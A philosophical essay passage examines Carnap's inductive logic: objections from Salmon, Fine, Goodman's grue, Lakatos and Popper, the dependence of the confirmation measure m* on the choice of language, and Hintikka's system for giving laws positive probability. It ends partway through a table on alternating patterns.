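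The charge of circularity matters only if Carnap meant m* to justify induction. In *Inductive Logic and Science* he said that inductive logic "merely intends to explicate" common practice. We judge an explication of warmth by whether it fits what people call warm, and nobody thinks this circular. If m* is likewise an explication, it could still be inaccurate, but agreement with practice is a proper test of it.

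### Salmon's argument from partial entailment

In the late 1960s the American philosopher Wesley Salmon argued that no measure can both capture partial entailment and allow learning. Groves (2015), in *Let's Reappraise Carnapian Inductive Logic!*, quotes him at length. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Degree of confirmation is supposed to be a logical relation because it is a degree of partial entailment.
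2. Distinct events are logically independent. Whatever colour the examined balls are, the others could be any colour.
3. Logically independent statements do not entail each other even partially, so learning one should not change the probability of the other.
4. m† meets this condition, but it makes learning from experience impossible.
5. m* allows learning only by violating the condition, so c* does not measure partial entailment.

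Salmon thought step 2 was "transparently analytic" and concluded that anyone who adopts c* has given up partial entailment as the basis of inductive logic.

The weak point is the move from step 2 to step 3. Step 2 means that all four combinations are possible for a and c: both P, only a, only c, or neither. Any regular measure allows for this by giving each combination a positive weight. m* gives them 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3. Step 3 also requires the probability that a and c are both P to equal the product of the separate probabilities, which is 1/4. This does not follow from the possibility of all four combinations. Salmon later defined complete independence by counting state descriptions, but counting them equally already means choosing m†.

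Step 3 does not single out m† either, because a measure that gives each individual an independent 9/10 chance of being P also meets it. Someone who accepted his conclusion would need a further reason to prefer 1/2 to 9/10.

Carnap had a way to find out what holds before anyone chooses weights. In 1945 Carnap defined a comparative relation, "e confirms h at least as highly as e′ confirms h′", that does not mention numbers. For e and e′ that are not contradictions, it holds if at least one of these conditions is met:

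- e entails h
- e′ entails that h′ is false
- "e′ and h′" entails "e and h", and e entails "h or e′"

The last condition means that every case favourable to h′ given e′ is favourable to h given e, and every case unfavourable to h given e is unfavourable to h′ given e′. Carnap proved that, in a finite language, the relation holds exactly when c(h, e) is at least c(h′, e′) on every regular measure.

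Some evidence passes this test. Learning that at least one of a and c is P never lowers the probability that a is P, whatever the weights. But the effect of learning that a is P on the probability that c is P depends on the weights. That probability falls under Prior B, stays the same under m† and rises under m*. So Salmon was right that c* goes beyond entailment, but c† does too, because irrelevance also depends on a choice of weights.

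### Jeffrey's and Kemeny's replies

Richard Jeffrey complained in 1967 that he could not tell what Salmon's principle meant. Logicians define independence for sentences, and Salmon had not explained what it means for events to be logically independent. Groves considers this objection too hasty and restates the principle as an axiom: if two sentences are logically independent, learning one leaves the probability of the other unchanged.

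Jeffrey had a point, though, because the axiom is too strong if "independent" has its usual meaning, that all four combinations of truth and falsity are possible for the two sentences. "At least one of a and b is P" and "at least one of b and c is P" are independent in this sense. In the table for three individuals, the first sentence is true on six of the eight lines, and both are true on five. So even under m†, learning the first raises the probability of the second from 3/4 to 5/6.

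No regular measure for three individuals satisfies the axiom. Take independent sentences e and h that are both true in a state description x and in at least one other, and let h′ be "h, but not x". Then e is also independent of h′. If learning e changes neither the probability of h nor that of h′, it can't change the probability of x, which is the difference between them. But e is true in x and rules out some other state descriptions, so learning e must raise the probability of x.

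We can repair the principle by applying it only to sentences with no atomic sentence in common, such as "a is P" and "b is P". The restricted principle is enough for Salmon's argument and for Groves's proof that the principle contradicts positive instantial relevance.

John Kemeny replied that choosing a confirmation function, choosing a rule of induction, and justifying induction are three separate tasks. He thought Hume had "spoken the definitive words" on justification, but that philosophers could still clarify how scientists predict the future and give them more precise tools for doing it. Groves agrees, and reads Carnap and his colleagues as wanting useful formal versions of inductive assumptions, not true axioms, so they could reject Salmon's principle whether or not it was true.

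This saves the programme by giving up the claim Salmon was attacking. He had said that he would have no serious misgivings about a theory that only explicated people's sense of correct induction. He objected to treating agreement with intuition as a justification, which he believed Carnap had begun to do. Groves finds it unclear why Salmon believed this, but Fine quotes a 1963 passage that supports Salmon's reading. In it, Carnap said that the reasons for accepting axioms of inductive logic are a priori and "based upon our intuitive judgments concerning inductive validity".

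### Can symmetries decide the matter?

If partial entailment can't determine the weights, perhaps a large enough set of symmetry conditions can. Fine argued that conditions as attractive as Carnap's contradict one another. Besides requiring a measure to treat individuals alike and to ignore the number of unexamined ones, he considered these two:

- Swapping Q-properties changes no probability.
- Adding predicates to the language changes no probability for sentences that do not contain them.

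He offered a proof that no regular measure can satisfy all of these conditions, and took it to suggest that there is no best confirmation function.

m* does fail to satisfy them all, because adding age to the census slows learning about sex. But Maher (2010), in *Explication of Inductive Probability*, proved that other measures satisfy every one of Fine's conditions. They use the λ rule with equal priors for the Q-properties and the same λ in every language, as when λ stays at 2 whether or not the census records age. Since λ can be any positive number, there are infinitely many such measures.

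A new predicate divides the existing Q-properties, as age divides "woman" into "young woman" and "old woman". Fine's proof seems to go wrong by treating new predicates as if they added Q-properties and left the existing ones in place.

Maher also denies that Q-properties should be interchangeable. A measure that treats them as interchangeable has to give them all the same prior probability, even if one is much broader than another. It also ignores any analogy between individuals that the evidence shows to differ in some respect.

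However, m†, which assigns each sentence the proportion of state descriptions in which it is true, also satisfies all of Fine's conditions. This proportion stays the same if we rename individuals, swap Q-properties or add predicates. The symmetries are therefore consistent with one another, but they do not require learning from experience. Carnap had to add separate axioms to require it, including positive instantial relevance, and these axioms produce the preference for uniform worlds in his later system.

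Even the decision to treat individuals alike can depend on facts. Groves quotes a late passage where Carnap contrasts throws of a die with daily weather reports. An ace is about as frequent after an ace as it is in general, but rain is much more frequent after rain. Carnap allowed that someone might accept symmetry for an investigation because they assume that each outcome doesn't depend on the one before it, or depends on it so little that the effect can be neglected.

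### Maher's sense of "logical"

Maher calls a function logical if its values follow from its definition without relying on contingent facts. He therefore rejects the objection that Carnap's symmetry axioms are not logical truths. The axioms are part of the function's definition, he argues, and so are analytic. He also does not think the choice of λ is arbitrary, because the value is chosen to fit the ordinary concept of probability given evidence. He concludes that Carnap's programme "isn't fundamentally misconceived".

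This is a fair defence of Carnap's use of "logical", but c† is logical in the same sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia's *Inductive Logic* suggests symmetry as a stricter test, but m† passes that too. The case for preferring m* must therefore rest on how well it fits the ordinary concept, which Maher agrees is vague.

### Keeping an open mind about proportions

A result in Fine's chapter suggests a better argument for learning. He proves that symmetrical measures extending to any number of individuals satisfy positive instantial relevance unless they fix the long-run proportion of some property in advance. m† fixes such a proportion, because it makes it certain that half of all individuals will be P in the long run.

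Suppose someone instead thinks the proportion is either 0.4 or 0.6, with probability 1/2 each. The probability that a is P is still 0.5. The probability that a and c are both P is the average of 0.16 and 0.36, which is 0.26. Learning that a is P therefore raises the probability that c is P from 0.5 to 0.52. These assumptions make uniform worlds more probable, though this person only meant to leave the proportion open.

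Carnap's reason for requiring regularity also counts against being certain of a long-run proportion in advance, since no later evidence could undo that certainty. If we extend his requirement from state descriptions to proportions, learning follows without any assumption that nature is uniform. This is probably the best case for calling the preference logical, though it does not determine how to distribute probability over the proportions, so many values of λ remain possible.

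The argument also relies on symmetry, which Hume had no reason to grant. A symmetrical measure gives fifty black balls followed by fifty white ones the same weight as each of the other roughly 10^29 arrangements of fifty black and fifty white balls. Every symmetrical measure therefore gives very little weight to the kind of world Hume worried about, in which the course of nature changes.

### What Carnap thought a justification could do

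Like Carnap, Herbert Feigl was a former member of the Vienna Circle, and Carnap used his distinction between validating induction and vindicating it. We vindicate a method by showing that it suits a given end, and Carnap wanted to do this by comparing methods. But he had pointed out in 1950 that, given any two inductive methods, each does better than the other in some worlds.

Suppose a bookmaker takes bets on whether a, b and c are P, one after another, and returns twice the stake on a correct answer. Each bettor starts with $1 and always divides all their money between "P" and "not P" in proportion to the probabilities they assign. Someone who uses m† puts half on each answer and finishes with $1. For someone who uses m*, each bet multiplies their money by twice the probability they gave to the actual outcome, so their final amount in dollars is eight times the m* weight of the actual state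 description. This is $2 in the two uniform worlds and 67 cents in the other six.

The weights in any measure add up to 1, so a measure that gives some worlds more weight than a rival does must give others less, and no bettor can come out ahead in every world. With 101 individuals, a bettor who uses m* does worse than one who uses m† in about 95 per cent of state descriptions, those in which between 41 and 60 individuals are P. The m* bettor always finishes with at least 12 cents, though, and has about 2.5 × 10^28 dollars if all 101 are P.

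To judge whether such a prize is worth the risk, we have to work out the expected winnings, which depend on how we weight the worlds. In the game with three individuals, the m* bettor's expected final sum is $1.33 if we use the weights of m*, and exactly $1 if we use those of m†.

We can compare the measures without weighting the worlds by asking how far each bettor can fall behind a rival. If m* and m† are the only competitors, m* is much safer, since its user can fall behind only by a factor of about eight. But the same test favours m† if we let every regular measure compete. For any state description, however disordered, some measure puts nearly all its weight on it, so the way to minimise the worst shortfall is to spread weight equally over all state descriptions, as m† does. The test favours m* only if we first exclude measures that bet heavily on a particular disordered world, and excluding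 them already favours order.

Carnap also came to think that theoretical reasons could bear on the choice of axioms. The philosopher Arthur Burks suggested that he treat that choice as an external question, about which framework to adopt, and the value of c(h, e) as a question internal to a framework. Carnap found the suggestion "illuminating", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia. In 1963 he appealed to intuitive judgements, including judgements about which bets are rational, and he titled a 1968 paper *Inductive logic and inductive intuition*.

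Intuition may be all anyone has to go on here, but it does not answer the circularity charge. Hume never denied that people find inductive inferences compelling. If our intuitions about induction come partly from experience of what has worked, as Fine suggests, then trusting them relies on induction. If they don't, we need some other reason to think them reliable.

On Carnap's view, m* makes induction possible only in the sense that someone who starts from it, unlike someone who starts from m†, can let observations of some individuals change their expectations about others without breaking the rules of probability. This implies nothing about whether the new expectations will be right. If a hundred black balls come out of an urn and then a hundred white ones, a person using m* gives black a probability of 101/102 just before the first white ball, and still gives it 1/2 after the last white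 one.

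## How the results depend on the choice of language

Even after m* is chosen, the degree of confirmation depends on the choice of language. Suppose we know only that one individual is P. If P is the only predicate in the language, the prediction rule (s1 + w)/(s + k) gives a probability of 2/3 that the next individual is P. Now add the predicate "heavy", which is unrelated to P and does not occur in the evidence. The number of Q-properties, k, doubles from 2 to 4, and the width of P, w, doubles from 1 to 2, because P now covers "P and heavy" and "P and not heavy". The probability falls to (1 + 2)/(1 + 4), or 3/5. With ten predicates in all, k is 1,024 and w is 512, so the probability is 513/1025, barely more than 1/2.

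| Predicates | k | After 1 P in 1 | After 100 Ps in 100 | Unbroken run of Ps that brings the probability to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2/3 | 0.990 | 8 |
| 2 | 4 | 3/5 | 0.981 | 16 |
| 5 | 32 | 17/33 | 0.879 | 128 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 513/1025 | 0.544 | 4,096 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.5000005 | 0.50005 | 4,194,304 |

The logical factor pulls the probability towards 1/2 and counts for as much as k observations. Each new predicate doubles k, and so doubles the factor's weight. Adding the predicate "heavy", for example, has this effect whether or not anyone has checked if the observed individuals are heavy. As the vocabulary grows, the predictions of m* get closer to those of m†.

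### Salmon's objection and the reply from completeness

Wesley Salmon argued that c* is inconsistent because it depends on the choice of language. "a is P" and "b is P" mean the same in a language with one predicate as in a language with two. Yet given "a is P", c* assigns "b is P" a probability of 2/3 in the first language and 3/5 in the second. The same problem arises for every method in Carnap's continuum that makes λ depend on the number of Q-properties.

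The inconsistency matters if degrees of confirmation are fair betting quotients. Someone who has seen that a is P and calculates in the smaller language should be willing to pay 66 cents for a bet that pays $1 if b is P. If they then calculate in the larger language, they should be willing to sell the bet for 61 cents. Making both trades would lose them 5 cents whether or not b is P.

A defender of c* can reply that we should use the more complete language, and that the one without "heavy" leaves out a way individuals can differ. If neither language contains the other, we can combine their vocabularies. Two equally complete languages will not conflict. Suppose one census records sex and age, and another records sex and whether a person is "matched", a made-up word for young women and old men. We can express the same things in either vocabulary, both have the same four Q-properties, and m*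 gives the same results in both.

In 1947, Carnap required that a language be able to express every purely qualitative property and relation before anyone applies inductive logic to it (MacBride 2021, *Rudolf Carnap and David Lewis on Metaphysics*). In 1950, he acknowledged that a degree of confirmation is relative "also with respect to the language system" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia's *Inductive Logic*).

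The reply removes the inconsistency, but it makes m* very hard to use. People can try to list their relevant evidence, but they have no comparable way to list all the properties things could have, including undiscovered ones, and without that list they don't know k. If the list is long, m* also loses its advantage over m†. In a world with twenty independent basic properties, observing a hundred Ps in a row would raise the probability of another P by only about 0.00005.

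Keeping λ at 2 in every language is a better remedy for Salmon's problem, because irrelevant predicates then make no difference. But the results still depend on which predicates are basic in the language. If "bachelor" is basic, the prior probability that a person is a bachelor is 1/2, and observing one bachelor raises it to 2/3. If the basic predicates are "man" and "married", a bachelor is an unmarried man, so the prior is 1/4, and observing one bachelor raises it only to 1/2.

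### Goodman's marbles

In these examples, the choice of language affects how quickly the probabilities change with the evidence. It can also affect which outcome the evidence makes more probable. In *A Query on Confirmation*, the American philosopher Nelson Goodman (1946) imagined drawing one marble from a bowl on each of the ninety-nine days up to and including VE Day, 8 May 1945. Every marble drawn is red, so we expect the next one to be red. He then defined S to mean "is drawn by VE Day and is red, or is drawn later and is not red". All ninety-nine marbles are also S. In a language whose only predicate is "red", m* gives a probability of 100/101 that the next marble is red. In a language whose only predicate is S, m* gives a probability of 100/101 that the next marble is S, which means that it is not red, because it is drawn after VE Day.

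Carnap required basic predicates to be logically independent, so "red" and S cannot both be basic in one language. Goodman thought this was little help, because a language with S alone is as admissible as a language with "red" alone. Carnap's widths do not distinguish the two predicates either, since all basic predicates have the same width. We can also define S without any reference to time, as "is red and is not a100, or is not red and is a100", where a100 is the name of the hundredth marble.

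Goodman also showed that the results depend on what we count as an individual. In an example he credited to the philosopher Carl Hempel, a machine tosses up one ball a minute, and every third ball is red. We watch 96 tosses and want to know how probable it is that the next three will be non-red, non-red and red. If each toss is an individual and "red" is the only predicate, m* gives 65/98 × 66/99 × 33/100, or about 0.146. If each group of three tosses is an individual and the only predicate is "two non-red balls and then a red one", all 32 observed groups have it, and the probability is 33/34.

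The larger figure takes account of the order of the tosses, but that does not show it is right. Suppose the 96 tosses had come out in a completely irregular order. We could count the whole series as one individual and introduce a predicate for exactly that order of colours. m* would then give a probability of 2/3 that the next 96 tosses repeat it exactly. If we put everything we observed into the description, including the date of each toss, no repetition would be possible. People evidently select some patterns and ignore others, and Goodman thought that nobody had yet formulated the criteria they use.

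### Three emeralds

In *Fact, Fiction and Forecast* (1955), Goodman replaced S with *grue*, the predicate that made the problem famous. An emerald is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a certain time t, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before t. Take three emeralds, a, b and c, each either green or blue. Someone examines a and b before t, and nobody examines c until later. m* weights the eight possible worlds as follows.

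| a | b | c | m* with "green" as basic | m* with "grue" as basic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| green | green | green | 1/4 | 1/12 |
| green | green | blue | 1/12 | 1/4 |
| green | blue | green | 1/12 | 1/12 |
| green | blue | blue | 1/12 | 1/12 |
| blue | green | green | 1/12 | 1/12 |
| blue | green | blue | 1/12 | 1/12 |
| blue | blue | green | 1/12 | 1/4 |
| blue | blue | blue | 1/4 | 1/12 |

If a and b are green, only the first two rows remain. With "green" as the basic predicate, the probability that c is also green is (1/4)/(1/4 + 1/12), or 3/4. With "grue" as the basic predicate, the two weights are swapped, and the probability that c is blue is 3/4. Both calculations use the same measure and observations, but the results differ because m* gives more weight to uniform worlds, and in the world where a and b are green and c is blue, all three emeralds are grue.

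The completeness reply does not help here because neither language is more complete. Once we fix which emeralds were examined before t, both describe exactly the same eight worlds.

Whether a measure is symmetric also depends on the language. In the last column, "green, green, blue" has three times the weight of "green, blue, green", although they differ only in swapping b and c. Someone who speaks of green and blue will say that these weights treat the emeralds differently, but someone who speaks of grue will reply that all three emeralds are grue in the first world and only one is in the second, so there is no reason to weight the worlds equally. Carnap's principle that logic should treat all individuals alike therefore excludes different measures in different languages. m† gives each world 1/8 in both languages, but only because the emeralds are independent under it, so observing some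 of them does not change the probabilities for the others.

### Carnap's replies

Carnap answered the 1946 paper in 1947. He called a property *projectible* if a higher frequency in a sample always raises the probability that an unobserved individual has the property. He divided properties into three kinds. Purely qualitative ones, such as a shade of blue, can be expressed without naming any individual or position. Purely positional ones, such as "is position 23", only pick out a position. Mixed ones, such as Goodman's S, combine the two. Carnap suggested tentatively that all purely qualitative properties are projectible, that purely positional ones are not, and that mixed ones probably are not either.

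Carnap also required basic predicates to stand for simple properties, which have no simpler components. On this view, "dog", "raven" and "milk" need analysis before anyone can apply inductive logic to them. So does S, and he said it would need analysis even if English had a single word for it.

Carnap required basic predicates to express simple properties and to be logically independent. These requirements conflict if each shade of blue is a simple property, as in his own example, because nothing can be two shades of blue all over. His later systems avoid this conflict by treating the colours as a set of mutually exclusive alternatives, as the λ rule does.

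Goodman replied, also in 1947, that he could not understand what it meant for a property to be simple in itself. He argued that whether we can analyse a property depends on the method of analysis and on what we take as given, much as whether a body is moving depends on the frame of reference. According to MacBride, Carnap admitted in 1948 to "a rather uneasy feeling" about absolute simplicity and absolute completeness, and hoped to replace them with relative concepts.

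By 1955 Goodman had a neater argument, which used a second invented word, "bleen". An emerald is bleen if it is blue and someone examines it before t, or if it is green and nobody examines it before t. We define "grue" and "bleen" in terms of green, blue and a time. But someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" could define "green" as "grue if someone examines it before t, and otherwise bleen". For this person, "green" is the predicate defined in terms of a time. Goodman concluded that whether a predicate is qualitative depends on the language, so Carnap could not use that property to decide which language is right.

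MacBride thinks this argument does not refute Carnap's claim. It shows that we can state the conditions for being green using "grue" and "bleen", but Carnap had claimed that green itself is a simple property, however people describe it. MacBride therefore considers Goodman's 1947 complaint the stronger one. This seems right about the 1947 reply, but it leaves Carnap with a claim about the nature of properties that no logical test can settle. MacBride calls the claim metaphysical, though Carnap is better known for opposing metaphysics, and compares it to David Lewis's later view that some properties are more natural than others.

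Goodman's solution appealed to the history of language. People have used "green" in far more predictions than "grue", so "green" is better *entrenched*, and we should project it. Carnap could hardly adopt this solution, because his prior was supposed to rest on logic alone.

Carnap returned to the problem in "A Basic System of Inductive Logic", where he distinguished descriptional attributes, such as blue and green, from those that also involve location, such as grue. He wrote that an axiom valid for blue and green must include a condition that excludes grue. He added that any argument that the condition does exclude grue belongs to applied inductive logic, where the predicates have meanings, not to the pure theory, where people only derive theorems from axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia's *Inductive Logic* therefore treats grue, in Carnap's philosophy, as a practical question about which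 language to adopt, and points out that everyone who chooses scientific concepts faces it.

### Groves's defence

Many philosophers think Goodman's grue riddle refutes Carnap's theory. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation and Induction* describes his attempt to construct a purely syntactical logical measure as a failure, and uses the riddle to illustrate why. Such a measure depends on the form of sentences and not on what their predicates mean.

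Groves replies that Carnap was not looking for axioms that would suit every interpretation of the predicates. He quotes Richard Jeffrey, who wrote in 1966, while working closely with Carnap, that anyone choosing a confirmation function for a language must consider what its predicates mean. Jeffrey thought this lesson would seem deadly to a philosopher with Goodman's scruples about meaning, but that for Carnap it was "expected, and salutary".

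Once we take meanings into account, we can describe green and grue in one system without contradiction. Groves proposes requiring positive instantial relevance for "green" and not for "grue". The measure in the "green" column of the emerald table already behaves this way. Before any observation, the probability that c is grue, and therefore blue, is 1/2. It falls to 1/3 if a is green and to 1/4 if b is green as well, even though a and b are then both grue.

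Groves also warns against dismissing grue as a silly property, because ordinary properties can fail to be projectible. Someone who believes a tube of fruit pastilles contains at most four blackcurrant ones should think another blackcurrant less likely after finding one. An ecologist who sees a lone tiger may expect fewer tigers at that spot than they did before the sighting, since it suggests the territory does not belong to a mother with cubs.

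These cases are easier for Carnap than grue. The person with the pastilles knows something about how the makers fill the tubes, and the ecologist knows something about how tigers live. Both can start from a prior that favours uniformity and let this knowledge reverse the prior's effect. Grue raises the question of which prior to choose before one has any such knowledge.

Groves accepts that Carnap's theory can't show that projecting green is justified and projecting grue is not. He thinks this is no special defect, since nobody else has shown it either and Carnap was not trying to. That is fair if inductive logic only formalises assumptions that people bring to it. But it means that m* favours uniformity only in the respects that someone has already chosen as basic. The formula for m* only counts individuals and Q-properties, so it gives no basis for that choice.

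### Lakatos on changing languages

Even if everyone agreed to prefer "green" to "grue", scientists would go on changing their vocabulary. Imre Lakatos, a Hungarian-born philosopher of science and an ally of Karl Popper, made this the basis of a wider attack on Carnap's programme in a long essay published in 1968. The essay appeared in the proceedings of a 1965 London conference that Lakatos had helped to organise and at which Carnap spoke.

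In Groves's reconstruction of Lakatos's argument, Carnap set out to build a complete language of science and to find axioms for it that inductive intuition would show to be true. But new theories sometimes change the language of science so much that they alter which statements support which others, so nobody can know that a given confirmation function will survive the next new theory. Lakatos wrote that "the growth of science may destroy any particular confirmation theory", and that the inductive machine may need reprogramming after each major advance. He believed that Carnap had responded by giving up the attempt to judge whether beliefs are rational and settling for a calculus of coherent beliefs, which Lakatos called the abdication of "the inductive judge". By Lakatos's theory of how research programmes succeed and fail, giving up a central aim was a sign of degeneration.

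Under m*, adding a predicate to the language can change the probability of a prediction. Suppose scientists have ten predicates, including P, and have observed 1,024 individuals, all of them P. The probability that the next individual is P is then 3/4. If they discover a new basic property and add a predicate for it, the probability drops to 2/3, although they have learned nothing more about P. A fixed λ would prevent this drop, but it would not help when scientists redraw their categories. For example, an air-breathing whale was evidence about how fish breathe until zoologists stopped classing whales as fish.

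Groves replies that Carnap could not have abandoned the search for true axioms because he never began it. Carnap had always judged axioms by how useful they were for a purpose, and in 1950 he described his system as a "critically corrected reconstruction" of the inductive thinking people already do. Groves concedes that some of Carnap's wording in that book is misleading. Carnap called statements of inductive logic analytic, meaning that they follow from the rules of a given system, but Lakatos took him to mean that the choice of system is analytic too.

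French (2015), in *Philosophy as Conceptual Engineering*, similarly reads Carnap as wanting a good enough inductive logic rather than the correct one. He quotes a 1966 remark in which Carnap calls the rules of inductive logic tentative and says, "We can never claim that our method is perfect."

Carnap's texts support Groves on the choice of a measure. Carnap never claimed that m* was the only adequate one, and by 1952 he was comparing inductive methods to saws and automobiles. The texts support Groves less well on the axioms. In 1950 Carnap described his task as narrowing down the class of confirmation functions and "finally selecting one of them". In the same book he defended symmetry by appealing to rationality, and not only to usefulness, arguing that a person who knows nothing about c or d has "no rational reasons" to expect one to be P more than the other.

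Carnap continued to judge rationality, contrary to what Lakatos claimed, though Lakatos was right that Carnap's standards came to exclude fewer and fewer functions. In "A Basic System of Inductive Logic", published after his death, Carnap still held that an initial measure must be symmetrical to represent rational credibility. Groves himself says that Carnap regarded symmetry as a constraint of rationality for someone who has not yet observed anything. According to *Inductive Logic*, Carnap's approach to choosing a method became more rationalistic after 1952. We don't know how Carnap would have answered Lakatos's charge. He wrote to Lakatos about an early draft and asked him not to publish it in the volume, but that draft did not yet contain the main argument.

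Groves's reply does not remove the difficulty about language, which does not depend on Carnap's aims. Carnap could agree that scientists who adopt a new language need a new prior, and tell them to condition it on all their old evidence. But they can do so only if they can restate that evidence in the new language. If an old logbook records only that a hundred "fish" came up to breathe, a zoologist can't tell how many were whales, and Carnap's theory has no rule for handling the report.

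## Laws and patterns the measures cannot learn

Even people who agree on a language and a measure cannot learn some laws and patterns. Under m* and most related measures, no amount of evidence can raise the probability of a universal law about an infinite world above zero. Someone who uses m* and sees two outcomes alternate a million times still can't predict the next one better than by tossing a coin. In 1963 the American philosopher Hilary Putnam published a proof that no measure whose values we can compute lets us learn every regular pattern.

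### The probability of a law

Suppose that a language has one predicate, P, and that someone has examined s individuals out of N and found that all are P. The law "all individuals are P" is true if the other N − s are P too. Applying the prediction rule N − s times gives the probability of this:

(s + 1)/(s + 2) × (s + 2)/(s + 3) × ... × N/(N + 1) = (s + 1)/(N + 1)

After 1,000 favourable cases in a population of a million, the law's probability is 1,001/1,000,001, or about 0.001. For the same number of favourable cases, this probability approaches zero as the population grows. Carnap defined degrees of confirmation for an infinite population as the limits of the finite values, so in an infinite population the law has probability zero after any finite number of favourable cases.

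Laws that exclude more are less probable still. The law that all swans are white excludes non-white swans. If the excluded property has width w, then the probability of the law after s cases without an exception is

C(s + k − 1, w) / C(N + k − 1, w)

which is roughly (s/N)^w when s is large. In a language with only "red" and "poisonous", the law that all red mushrooms are poisonous excludes one Q-property, and 1,000 cases in a million again give it a probability of about 0.001. If we add "spotted", the same law excludes two Q-properties, and its probability falls to about one in a million.

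A smaller λ raises the probability of a law only in finite populations. With one predicate and λ = 1, a law about a population of a million has a probability of about 3 per cent after 1,000 favourable cases. In an infinite population, its probability is zero for every λ above zero.

Someone who uses m* for an infinite population is therefore certain that every law has an exception. If the predicates are "human" and "mortal", they are certain that there is an immortal human, however many people have died. They can still become confident that a law is nearly true. After observing 1,000 individuals, all of them P, the probability that at least 99 per cent of individuals are P is about 0.99996. But the probability that 100 per cent are P is still zero, because m* spreads its prior evenly over all proportions from 0 to 1 and so gives no single proportion a positive probability.

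### Popper's objection

Karl Popper, an Austrian-born philosopher of science, repeatedly objected that Carnap's inductive logic could not capture reasoning about hypotheses such as "all ravens are black". Groves cites *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* as one place where he did so. Popper accepted that a universal law has probability zero in an infinite universe, and pointed out that scientists value laws that rule out a great deal, which makes those laws less probable. He concluded that the support a law gains by surviving severe tests is not a probability.

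Under Carnap's formula, stronger laws are less probable, as Popper held. However, Popper's conclusion depends on the laws' initial probability being exactly zero. If that probability could be small but positive, a strong law could start out less probable than a weak one and still become highly probable after enough tests.

### Carnap's engineer

Carnap had discussed the result in 1945. He imagined asking an engineer who is building a bridge why he trusts the laws of mechanics. The engineer might call them "very reliable" or "amply confirmed by numerous experiences". Carnap took this to mean that the engineer would bet on this bridge not being an exception to the laws, rather than on there being no exception among billions of cases throughout space and time.

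Carnap therefore defined the *instance confirmation* of a law as the probability that the next individual obeys it. After 1,000 favourable cases, this probability is 1001/1002, whether the population is a million or infinite. He also defined a narrower version for laws such as "all swans are white", because anything that is not a swan trivially obeys this law. Suppose the predicates are "swan" and "white", and someone has examined a thousand things, none of them a swan. The instance confirmation of the law is 1003/1004, but the probability that the next swan is white is only 1/2. Carnap called the second probability the *qualified-instance confirmation* and thought it was often closer to what people mean by a reliable law.

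He added that the engineer might have in mind all the bridges of his career, or all those that anyone will build in the next thousand years. But the probability falls quickly as the number of future cases grows. These are the values after 1,000 favourable cases, with one predicate:

| Future cases | Probability that all of them obey the law |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.999 |
| 100 | 0.909 |
| 1,000 | 0.500 |
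| 10,000 | 0.091 |
| 999,000 | 0.001 |
| unlimited | 0 |

The laws of mechanics have far more than a thousand favourable cases, but the same limit applies to them. Someone who uses m* can be confident that a law will hold for the next n cases only if n is small compared with the number of cases so far.

A more basic difficulty is that scientists also assess laws themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia's *Inductive Logic* observes that a physicist might want to give a hypothesised law a positive probability. Instance confirmation does not replace such a judgement, because a law known to be false can have high instance confirmation. If one of the 1,000 observed individuals is not P, the law is refuted, but its instance confirmation falls only from 1001/1002 to 1000/1002. Instance confirmation also hardly distinguishes Newton's theory of gravity from Einstein's if we judge them by their almost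 identical predictions about bridges, but physicists still wanted to know which theory was right.

Carnap thought people had overestimated the role of universal laws in induction, since we can predict the next case directly from past ones. In 1950 he also argued that inductive logic can be useful without covering everything scientists do. He did not expect anyone to apply it to general relativity, for instance. Groves considers this the best reply to Popper and extends it to simple laws such as "all ravens are black". But m* gives general relativity no probability only because Carnap's language cannot express the theory. The raven law can be expressed in that language, and m* gives it a probability of zero in an infinite population.

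### Hintikka's system

In 1963 Carnap agreed that it would be interesting to study systems that give laws a positive probability. The Finnish philosopher Jaakko Hintikka built a family of them in *A Two-Dimensional Continuum of Inductive Methods* (1966). He first divided the weight among hypotheses about which Q-properties have instances. With one predicate there are three such hypotheses: everything is P, nothing is P, or some things are P and others are not. For the four Q-properties in the census there are fifteen. He then divided each hypothesis's weight among the state descriptions that fit it, applying the λ rule only to the kinds of individual the hypothesis allows.

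Suppose that the population is infinite, that the three hypotheses about P each get 1/3, and that λ is 2. If everything is P, a run of s Ps has probability 1. If some things are P and others are not, the run has the same probability as under m*, which is

1/2 × 2/3 × ... × s/(s + 1) = 1/(s + 1)

If nothing is P, it has probability 0. The probability that everything is P, given s Ps and no exceptions, is therefore

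1 / (1 + 1/(s + 1)) = (s + 1)/(s + 2)

After 1,000 Ps, the law itself has probability 1001/1002. Carnap could assign that figure only to the next instance being a P. Here, the chance that the next instance is an exception is only about one in a million.

The equal thirds were one choice among many. Hintikka introduced a second number, α (alpha), and made the prior weight of each hypothesis proportional to the probability, by Carnap's λ rule, that α individuals would all fit it. If α is 0, the hypotheses have equal weights. Suppose instead that α is 9 and λ is 2. Nine individuals would all be P with probability 1/10 and all not P with probability 1/10, and they would fit the third hypothesis whatever they were like. The weights are then 1/12, 1/12 and 10/12. With λ = 2, the probability of the law after s favourable cases is

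(s + 1)/(s + α + 2)

The law reaches a probability of 1/2 when s equals α. Someone with α = 1,000 needs 1,000 favourable cases to think the law as likely as not. After the same 1,000 cases, someone with α = 1,000,000 would give it a probability of only about 0.001. As α grows without limit, the probability goes to zero, as it does under Carnap's rule.

Hintikka's system answers Popper's objection mathematically, since it allows laws to become highly probable. But it has two adjustable parameters where Carnap's continuum has one, and logic doesn't seem to determine α any more than it determines λ. Someone who picks a small α expects fewer kinds of thing to exist than someone who picks a large one.

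The system also gives up Johnson's postulate when there are three or more kinds, because its predictions depend on how many kinds have appeared so far. This is arguably an improvement, since a sample that keeps turning up new kinds is evidence that there are more to come. But the system helps only the laws that the basic predicates can express. If "grue" is basic, "everything is grue" gets the same initial weight as "everything is green" gets in a language where "green" is basic.

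### Patterns in the order of events

Hintikka's measures are still symmetrical, so they give the same weight to every ordering of the same individuals. This causes no trouble with laws like "all are P", where every individual is the same, but it hides patterns that depend on order. Suppose events strictly alternate between P and not P, starting with P. With one predicate, m* gives the correct next event the following probabilities.

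| Events so far | Ps among them | Correct next event | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | P | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1 | not P | 1/3 |
| 2 | 1 | P | 1/2 |
| 3 | 2 | not P | 2/5 |
| 4 | 2 | P | 1/2 |
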